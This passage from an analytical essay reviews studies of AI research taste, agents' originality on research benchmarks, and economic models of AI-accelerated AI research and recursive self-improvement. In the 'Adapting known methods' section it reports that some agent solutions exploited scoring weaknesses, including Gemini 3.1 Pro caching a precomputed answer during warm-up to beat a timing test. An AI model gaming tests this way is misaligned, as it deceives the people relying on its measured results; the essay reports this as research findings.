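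Copying the experts might not be an improvement. In the first study of AI-written ideas, reviewers' overall scores also correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and had almost no relation to feasibility. After people carried out the ideas, Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between the scores before and after. Nobody has carried out the proposals in TASTE, so a model that disagrees with the experts may sometimes be right.

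Experiments could settle some of the experts' disagreements. Of 129 disagreements that came up in discussion, 23% arose mainly from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. A further 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and ease differently, and 17% happened because someone had misread the proposal.

Baig and colleagues also describe a small trial from December 2025, in which they picked two of 40 AI-written proposals and secretly entered them in the project selection for an Anthropic research fellowship. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. The trial shows that a model could write a proposal that was average for that competition, and that experienced people can badly misjudge which of a model's ideas others will like.

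### Learning taste from citations

Citations are much more plentiful than expert ratings. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to build 720,341 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations. They used reinforcement learning to train models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. In testing, a model got credit for a pair only if it picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

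Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 69.7% to 82.7%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the period its training data covered. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. What the main version learned carried over to other measures too, since it predicted which of two conference submissions had better reviews 88.5% of the time.

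These scores are much higher than those on TASTE, but the task is easier. The two papers in each pair differ widely in citations, and an abstract usually reports what the researchers found. Choosing a paper after the results are known requires less foresight than choosing an experiment. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% with no special training, so a strong general model already had most of this ability.

Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes ideas. The model wrote several follow-ups to a highly cited paper, the judge compared them all in pairs, and each idea's share of wins became its reward. Three other AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. When the researchers instead used a judge that was not trained on citations, the resulting model's ideas still won 73.0% of the time, so learning from citations explains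 only a small part of the gain. No human experts rated the ideas and nobody carried them out, which is an important limitation given how the AI ideas fared in the study by Si and colleagues.

### Ideas that every label misses

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can ever be expected to receive, but they can count only those it has already received. Suppose one paper gets 30 citations a year for three years and then none, while another gets 2 in its first year, with the number doubling each year. The first leads by 90 to 14 after three years, but the second leads by 126 to 90 after six. A judge trained on the three-year counts would learn to prefer the first paper, even though the second has more impact by this definition. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The problem is worse for tests based on how quickly citations arrive, which Baig and colleagues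 list among the existing measures of taste.

Wang and colleagues found that early citation counts undervalue highly novel papers. Expert agreement has the same bias when most experts are sceptical of an unusual idea, and TASTE includes only pairs about which at least one expert was strongly confident. A rare idea that the field accepts only later can therefore score badly with reviewers, on early citation counts and in comparison with the next year's papers.

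A judge trained on such labels could be accurate on most pairs of ideas and still be worse than chance at finding breakthroughs. Suppose it picks the better of two ordinary ideas 80% of the time, but picks a potential breakthrough over an ordinary idea only 40% of the time. If one idea in 100 is a potential breakthrough, the judge's accuracy on random pairs is still about 79%. In a single-elimination tournament of 1,024 ideas containing one potential breakthrough, that idea would win about 0.01% of the time, roughly a tenth as often as if each match were decided by a coin toss. A laboratory that used this judge could benefit from reserving some of its tests for ideas chosen at random.

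The alternative is to train judges on what happened when people tried the ideas. Si and colleagues suggest using the results of past experiments to predict how well a new idea will work. In AI research, the label could be the gain in compute efficiency, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But most experiments are small, so a judge trained on them would undervalue ideas that help only at scale.

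## What AI agents do when they carry out AI research

For small experiments, researchers can already judge an idea by its results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared the experimental taste of AI models with that of human experts by giving both a fixed problem and measuring how much computing each needed to reach a given score.

### How TasteVal works

TasteVal has eight tasks, such as choosing training data, training language models and defending models against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers, but they published one they decided not to use. In it, the researcher picks 500 million words and word fragments from a pool about ten times as large, of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error across the languages.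 The nine languages count equally, but the pool has over 100 times as much Chinese as Zulu, so the researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu text and how much of the other text to throw out.

The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, programs it, runs it and reports the numbers without interpreting them. This keeps differences in programming skill out of the comparison. The 24 human experts used the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the expert baseline. Every attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

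The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert takes all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 16, the model's multiplier is 40/16, or 2.5. If the model instead ends its 40 hours at a score the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take a geometric mean over six runs per task and then over the tasks, so a multiplier of 2 on one task cancels a multiplier of 0.5 on another. They measure the weakest and strongest models against other models of similar ability and convert the results to the human scale.

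| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since (95% confidence interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). The interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier is also wide, at 1.15 to 4.37, because results vary greatly between tasks. Even so, an average Opus 5.5 run did better than the best expert attempt and cost $282, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's run.

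Final scores have risen much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The two measures can differ this much because extra hours bring little improvement late in a run. If the expert's score is 0.95 at hour 17 and 1 at hour 40, a model that reaches 1 at hour 17 is only 5% ahead at that point, but its multiplier is about 2.4.

Jaffe and Sherburn also made four of the tasks less well specified by hiding the scoring method and the data used to check progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier on these tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. Both models nearly always built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its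 training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. The newer model seems to have been better at choosing a measure of success, which is partly a matter of problem-finding.

### No inventions, by models or by experts

Jaffe and Sherburn then sorted 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes by originality. A Tuned submission follows an existing recipe and adjusts its settings. A Composed one combines published components in a way that nobody had published, a Modified one changes the structure of at least one component, and an Invented one contains a component that isn't in the literature.

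None of the 540 was Invented, and neither was any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, including those that failed. None of the experts' submissions was Invented either; 20% were Tuned, 72% were Composed and 8% were Modified.

The zero among 540 model submissions is more informative than the zero among roughly two dozen human submissions. If submissions were independent, finding no inventions among 540 would be unsurprising as long as the true rate of invention was below about 0.6%. For the human submissions, the same limit is about 12%. Experts might therefore invent far more often than models without this test showing it. The 8% of human submissions that were Modified is also only about two submissions.

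The tasks give researchers little reason to invent, because someone with 40 hours on one chip and a reliable score can usually gain more by combining good published methods than by developing a new component that may not work. An expert who would try something radical in a three-year project might sensibly avoid doing so in 40 hours.

The classes also describe the structure of a solution, and a solution can be important without having a new structure. The Chinchilla correction would probably count as Tuned, because it only changed a ratio, and InstructGPT as Composed, because it applied an existing method. A model could therefore produce ideas as valuable as these without ever submitting anything labelled Invented.

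Another model, Claude Fable 5.0, assigned the labels. It could search the web and take up to 100 steps per submission. It could still have missed an obscure precedent and labelled an old idea as new, or hidden an invention by mistaking a loose resemblance for a precedent. The second mistake would have affected the experts' submissions too, so it's a better reason to doubt the counts of zero inventions than to doubt the comparison between people and models.

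*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses a more careful procedure. Three Claude models each judge an idea twice, scoring its distance from earlier work separately from how obvious it was. Separate scores are useful because an idea can be close to published work and still be hard to think of.

### Adapting known methods

Other studies of AI agents also find much more adaptation than invention. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 36 engineering and research tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The researchers kept each model's best of three attempts at each task, which left 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these by type, and the researchers checked every solution it called novel.

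The largest group, 111 solutions (44%), added several established techniques to a standard approach. Only three (1.2%) were novel. Another 16 exploited a weakness in the scoring. In a related experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up a standard calculation. It did the calculation during the warm-up, stored the answer and returned it when the timing started.

The three novel solutions used familiar parts. For example, Kimi K2.7 Code treated predicting the next frame of a video as estimating how things move between frames and then correcting the errors. Li and colleagues attribute the novelty in all three to an insight about the particular task. They had no human comparison for novelty, so 1.2% might be low or ordinary for tasks like these.

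*When AI Designs AI* (2026) describes AI agents' methods as sets of choices, based on the range of choices people had made on the same task. Only 3.2% of the methods fell outside this range, and most recombined or slightly varied human designs. Each agent also repeated itself, typically using only three or four different sets of choices across up to ten successive solutions.

However, *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found that in machine-learning competitions, GPT-5 explored solutions further from earlier human work than human medallists did. Among the human medallists, gold winners had the most novel solutions and bronze winners the least novel. GPT-5's unusual approaches did not lead to better results, whether it refined them or dropped them. This suggests that agents can produce unusual ideas but are poor at choosing the useful ones or making them work, much as Ruthenis argued. Similarly,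 models in IdeaTaste covered a field's subjects much better than its solutions.

### Research questions without a score

All these tasks have a score that the agent can try to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on tasks without one, using what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

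One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data a model receives no longer matches the data it was built for. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Beforehand, the median estimate among twelve of the study's collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept.

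The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that crashed. Their initial ideas were reasonable, and reviewers said they resembled the original authors' first approaches. The personas paper's highest rating was 3 out of 4 for originality, compared with 2 for quality and 1 for clarity.

When early results were disappointing, the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then failed to find better ones. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It then argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for was impossible, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

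More money would probably not have helped, since both agents left over half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers also raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent used up its budget in about two days and still made no new contribution.

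Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months developing answers of their own. Nobody gave a human team the same six days, and the rules required a paper even if the agent had nothing worth reporting. The collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or had become stuck on their early conclusions.

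Still, Opus 4.8 did much better on TasteVal than in the shadow evaluations. On TasteVal, where it had a score to improve, it needed only slightly more computing than the best expert, and its final results were about as good. In the shadow evaluations, which gave it no score, it produced two papers that experts firmly rejected. A model that designs the next experiment well evidently may not be able to tell when a whole line of research needs rethinking. But newer models have far surpassed Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, and nobody has yet repeated the shadow evaluations with them.

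### Long runs on the speedrun

The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up early. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) examines what happens when agents keep going for days. It reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. They had eight powerful chips, up to about eight days and no internet access.

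Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps and closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 came next with 54%. These were the best of several runs. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, much less than Fable 5's lead of 194 steps.

No run produced a fundamentally new method. Most of the models found the same winning ideas, and the stronger ones did better because they ran their experiments more carefully. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad result, sometimes when a bug in their own code had caused it. In the best runs, the models repeated tests with borderline results, removed changes that had stopped helping, and returned to failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed.

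When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but better together. This habit could matter for deeper discoveries, because a search that keeps only immediate improvements could miss such pairs. The transformer, for example, needed such a pair: removing the recurrent network and adding a way to mark word order.

Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty and couldn't tell whether the speedrun or the models caused it. Agents in its earlier experiments had relied too heavily on other contestants' published entries, and cutting off internet access seemed to make the agents slightly more creative.

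METR added cost to the comparison by defining an expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR started six agents from the speedrun's 78th record and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. It estimated from interviews with contestants that people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement.

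Claude Opus 4.8 made the method about 1.5% faster and had the longest horizon, $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300, while two older models made no real progress. These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of the human labour needed for a 1% improvement. If that cost were $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it were $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400.

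The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best agents' ideas good enough to accept, but described most of them as adjustments to settings. His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by examining how long each training step took. This is useful engineering of a kind people often contribute, and it would count as moderate on METR's scale of optimization depth.

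Newer models may have no expenditure horizon on some problems. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people for less money on four TasteVal tasks, so the two cost curves never crossed within the budgets they tested.

### The strongest positive cases

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies evolutionary search to computer programs. One of its results was a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication on Google's chips, which cut the training time of Gemini models by about 1%. This is a moderate change because it needs expertise but keeps the same basic method.

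AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. This is the best candidate for a deep idea among these cases, because people had worked on such algorithms for decades without finding it. But researchers had already defined the problem and knew how to check an answer, and the result brought no practical gain large enough to make it a breakthrough in AI research.

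In Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent tried 700 changes to a small model's training and kept about 20. The work was mostly shallow. The gain was worthwhile, but it came from many quick tests rather than one unusual idea.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are harder to grade. One group of agents worked on training a strong model using labels from a weaker one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the cases where agents beat human experts on a measurable task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents produced seven training methods, each for a different known fault in a model's behaviour. The researchers chose these from the leading methods by how well they worked on cases not used to develop them.

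Designing a training method that carries over to new cases takes expertise, so the work is at least moderate, and individual methods may be deep. METR's definition of a breakthrough requires wide adoption, and none of the methods has had time for that. People had already identified the faults and built the tests, so the agents' success doesn't show that the agents could have found the faults themselves.

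### Whether ideas get deeper as skill improves

If practice at incremental work also produces deeper ideas, stronger models should submit more original solutions. TasteVal provides some evidence that they do. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 of any model's submissions was classed as Modified, and such submissions have since become more common. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were classed as Tuned, while most from runs above 0.5 were classed as Composed.

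This change is real, but it covers only the lower part of the scale and may have a simple explanation. Combining several good techniques raises the score, so any model that gets better at raising scores will submit more combinations. The Modified submissions might have a similar explanation, if changing a component is the next thing to try once the standard combinations run out. If so, depth increases when it raises the score, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that harder tasks will lead to deeper ideas.

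However, the compute multiplier rose about 85-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5 without any inventions. The three novel solutions that Li and colleagues found came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0, and none came from the two models with the best peak scores. But with only three solutions, those two models would be left out by chance about 36% of the time if all seven models were equally likely to produce each one.

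How strongly the lack of inventions counts against the optimist depends on how often a capable inventor would invent something in TasteVal. If they would do so once in 100 submissions, the chance of seeing no inventions in 540 is about 0.4%, and the result would be strong evidence against the models. If they would do so once in 1,000, the chance is 58%, and the result would be very weak evidence. The human sample is too small to determine which rate is more accurate.

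A general inability to have deep ideas is also an unlikely explanation, because AI systems found surprising arguments in mathematics in the same year. The difference may lie in the tests. A proof checker accepts strange arguments as readily as familiar ones, and the familiar ones have already failed on famous conjectures. In TasteVal, however, familiar methods were enough to beat the experts.

The later speedrun records are a better comparison because a third of them were inventions. When METR started agents from that stage, the agents mostly adjusted settings. This is stronger evidence than the zero in TasteVal that agents don't produce deep ideas, but newer models have already surpassed the ones METR tested.

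## What follows if only incremental research is automated

Suppose the sceptic is right that AI agents can improve methods but not invent them. The record so far mostly fits this. No model invented a new component in TasteVal, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that agents achieved at most 15% of the gain from a training method that people had recently invented. AI progress could still speed up, but simple models give different estimates of how much and for how long.

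### Agents first, then people

Cunningham and Shetty built their apple-picking model for this case. People can reach every apple on the tree, while agents can reach only the lowest share λ. People find the apples within their reach at rate r_H, and agents at rate r_A.

Let λ be 0.8, r_A be 5 and r_H be 1. On an untouched tree, agents pick at a rate of 0.8 × 5 = 4 per unit of money and people at a rate of 1, so the laboratory should start with agents. Their rate falls as the low apples run out. Once they have picked all but a sixteenth of the low apples, 5% of the tree's original apples remain within their reach and 20% above it. Agents then pick at 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, and people, who can search the whole tree, pick at 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The laboratory reaches this point after spending ln(16)/5, or about 0.55, on agents, and it should spend the rest of its money on people. However much more it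 spent on agents, they could pick at most the remaining 5% and would leave the 20% above their reach.

People working alone would have needed 1.39 units of money to pick the same three quarters of the apples, so the agents save 0.83 units. The saving stays the same however many more apples the laboratory picks, so it shrinks as a share of what people alone would cost, from 60% for the first 75% of the apples to 28% for the first 95% and 18% for the first 99%.

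### One jump or a lasting acceleration

Most economic models of AI-assisted research assume either that AI makes each researcher more productive or that computers replace researchers. In both kinds of model, better AI permanently speeds up progress. In the apple-picking model, the agents cause a single jump and then progress returns to its old rate, because people remove the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar before and after the agents' turn.

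Later generations of agents can cause further jumps. In the example, suppose a new generation can reach half of the apples that were too high for the last one. Agents are then worth using until the share left on the tree halves again, from 25% to 12.5%. If people spend one unit a year, they cut what is left by a factor of about 2.7 each year. One new generation a year would double that factor to 5.4, which on a logarithmic scale is 69% faster than people alone. A regular series of one-time jumps can therefore look like a lasting acceleration, as long as each generation reaches higher than the last.

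Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smooth partly for this reason. They also point out that people use AI as a tool in their own work, and that each human discovery gives agents new things to find. Their model leaves out both effects. The second matters to the sceptic's case. An insight like the transformer makes years of small improvements possible, and agents could now make those much faster, but they would eventually run out of work if the insights stopped.

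### Agents that improve the next agents

Agents that work on AI itself can also extend the reach of their successors. In the recursive version of the model, each generation picks every apple it can reach, and the next generation's reach is β(a − ā), where a is the total number of apples that people and agents have picked, ā is the number needed before agents are useful, and β is how much each further apple adds to their reach. Progress sustains itself without people if βf > 1, where f is the density of apples at the agents' current height.

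For example, suppose one generation reaches a centimetre higher than the last. If the apples in that centimetre raise the next generation's reach by 1.5 centimetres, and the density of apples stays the same, the next gain is 2.25 centimetres, then 3.4, and the tenth is 38. If they raise it by only half a centimetre, each gain is half the one before, and the gains never total more than two centimetres.

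The outcome therefore depends on how many improvements lie just beyond what agents can already do. If there were none, the process would stop, even if many harder improvements remained, until people had made enough of those to lift the agents past the gap. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and do not estimate how closely spaced the improvements are. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects coding agents to bring a year or more of rapid progress, but does not expect self-improvement to lead to a runaway acceleration.

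### Lego or general relativity

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to. He says people occasionally have an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer or mixture-of-experts models, but most of the time they take a working system, make some part of it bigger, fix what breaks and repeat. AI agents can already do much of this work, so he expects they could keep improving AI without new insights, although more slowly than with them.

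Clark gives a 30% chance that a leading model will train its own successor without human help by the end of 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028. He doesn't expect it sooner because he thinks research needs some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to Lego, since a lack of creativity would cause no delay if the bricks were enough. If no model has trained its own successor by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental flaw and that people will have to invent a way past it.

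Training a successor is also easier than sustaining the pace of progress. An agent could run a company's existing training process from start to finish and still produce a model hardly better than itself. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that two ideas account for most of the past gain in efficiency, progress would eventually slow a lot without new ideas. The slowdown might not be immediate, because the transformer's advantage grows as companies use more compute.

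Some of Clark's evidence is already out of date. He noted that in the ten years since AlphaGo's move 37, no more impressive flash of insight had replaced it, and he took this as a weak sign against AI creativity. Six months later, as Williams reported, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

### A return to the age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave nearly the opposite view in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. By his account, researchers used to try things and look for interesting results, until companies learned from scaling laws and GPT-3 that more data and compute would reliably produce a better model. That made scaling a much safer investment than research. He thinks this no longer holds, because the supply of text is finite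 and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform what models can do.

Sutskever thinks the fundamental problem is that models generalise far worse than people. He expects the leading companies' approach to stall, although they may still earn enormous revenues. He expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. In the 1990s, he says, researchers had good ideas but their computers were too small to prove them. Now there are "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". If so, ideas are the main shortage, and agents that only do engineering would relieve a lesser one.

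Clark and Sutskever disagree mostly about how much more progress the existing recipe can provide. Neither is neutral, since Clark's company, Anthropic, has grown by scaling that recipe and Sutskever founded his company to look for another.

### More tests of big ideas

Engineering agents could also speed up breakthroughs indirectly, by giving researchers time to test more ideas. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that agents can cut the time spent on surveying literature, processing data and reimplementing earlier methods from weeks to days, so researchers can pursue more speculative ideas and drop dead ends sooner. The paper doesn't measure this directly, and its nearest comparisons are a programming task that people finished 55.8% faster with AI and customer-support work in which AI raised productivity by 14%.

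Suppose that testing an idea takes a researcher ten weeks, two to think it through and eight to build and run the experiment. If agents make the experimental work ten times faster, the whole test takes 2.8 weeks. A group that used to test 50 ideas a year can then test about 179. If one idea in 200 is a breakthrough, the group will have one about every 13 months instead of every four years, even though the agents contribute no deep ideas.

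This works only if the researchers have 179 ideas worth testing, which Sutskever's remark about companies and ideas gives some reason to doubt. They also need enough compute. If the group can run only 100 experiments a year, it will have a breakthrough every two years.

Sutskever's examples suggest that compute for a first test may not be a serious obstacle. AlexNet needed two graphics chips, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he guesses equal about two of today's chips. Patel objected that the transformer convinced people only as they tested it at increasing scale, so a company with 50 ideas may need a lot of compute to tell which one is the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but thinks his company has enough compute.

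### If insight takes a fixed share of the work

The ten-week example is a case of Amdahl's law. If people must do a share s of the work at their old speed, and AI makes the rest k times faster, the whole process becomes

1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. When s is 20%, the speedup is 3.6x for k = 10 and 4.8x for k = 100, already close to the limit of 5x.

Anthropic argues that setting research directions, the part left to people, is a single-digit percentage of the total work, and concludes that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research taste. If that share were 5%, automating the rest could make research at most 20 times faster. If everything else became ten times faster, people's work would grow from 5% to 34% of the total time.

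A share of working hours may also be the wrong measure, because the lack of one idea can hold up a field for years, even if coming up with it takes only an afternoon. The human share might not stay fixed either. In what Toner and colleagues call the expanding-pie model, each time AI takes over some tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. The *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

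Amdahl's law assumes that the other work can't go ahead without the insight. Suppose instead that small improvements can continue in the meantime. If they normally supply a share m of progress and become k times more frequent, while insights arrive at the old rate, progress is mk + (1 − m) times as fast. With k = 10, this is about 2.1x if m is 12%, as Gundlach and colleagues' estimate would imply, and about 9x if m is 89%, as in the speedrun. The speedup has no upper limit as k grows, but the formula holds only until the small improvements run out, as they do in the apple-picking model.

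### If compute for experiments stays scarce

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster they would have to work for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast. Progress comes from both better methods and larger training runs. If each normally supplies half, and training runs grow at their usual rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

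She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so methods improve at a rate proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

The table combines her two assumptions with Amdahl's law. It shows the largest possible speedups if AI instantly does everything except the human share and compute for experiments does not increase.

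| Share of work that people do at their old speed | Research labour | Improvement of methods | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 20% | 5x | 2.2x | 1.6x |
| 5% | 20x | 4.5x | 2.7x |
| 1% | 100x | 10x | 5.5x |

Using the square root assumes that more labour can always make up for some of the missing compute, for instance through better-chosen experiments. If it can't, compute limits how fast methods can improve. Under the formula 2/(1/labour + 1/compute), where both start at 1, ten times the labour with the same compute improves methods 1.8 times as fast, and unlimited labour only twice as fast.

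Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and research labor can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham listed shortages of data, compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

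### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the current acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

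Under Cotra's assumptions, these figures imply a limit on the human share of the work. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, it has made progress 1.8 times as fast, which takes about 6.8 times the research labour. The work that people still do at their old speed would then be at most 15% of the total, or at most 37% with the 1.4x estimate.

Staff reports also suggest a large speedup, though they are less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Cotra writes that by November, staff were reporting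 about 12x with newer internal models.

If METR's estimate is right, AI can speed up progress substantially before it has shown that it can invent new methods. Sceptics can reply that the estimate relies mostly on tasks with clear answers, where current training brings the largest gains. A company could improve at such tasks twice as fast without getting closer to the better generalisation that Sutskever thinks is missing.

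The estimate also doesn't show whether the acceleration would last without better agents. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic's researchers received several new models during the year, and each could have sped up progress again before the gains from the last one faded. A year with the same model would be a better test. Progress would fall back towards its old rate if the apple-picking model is right, but would stay fast if AI simply makes researchers more productive.
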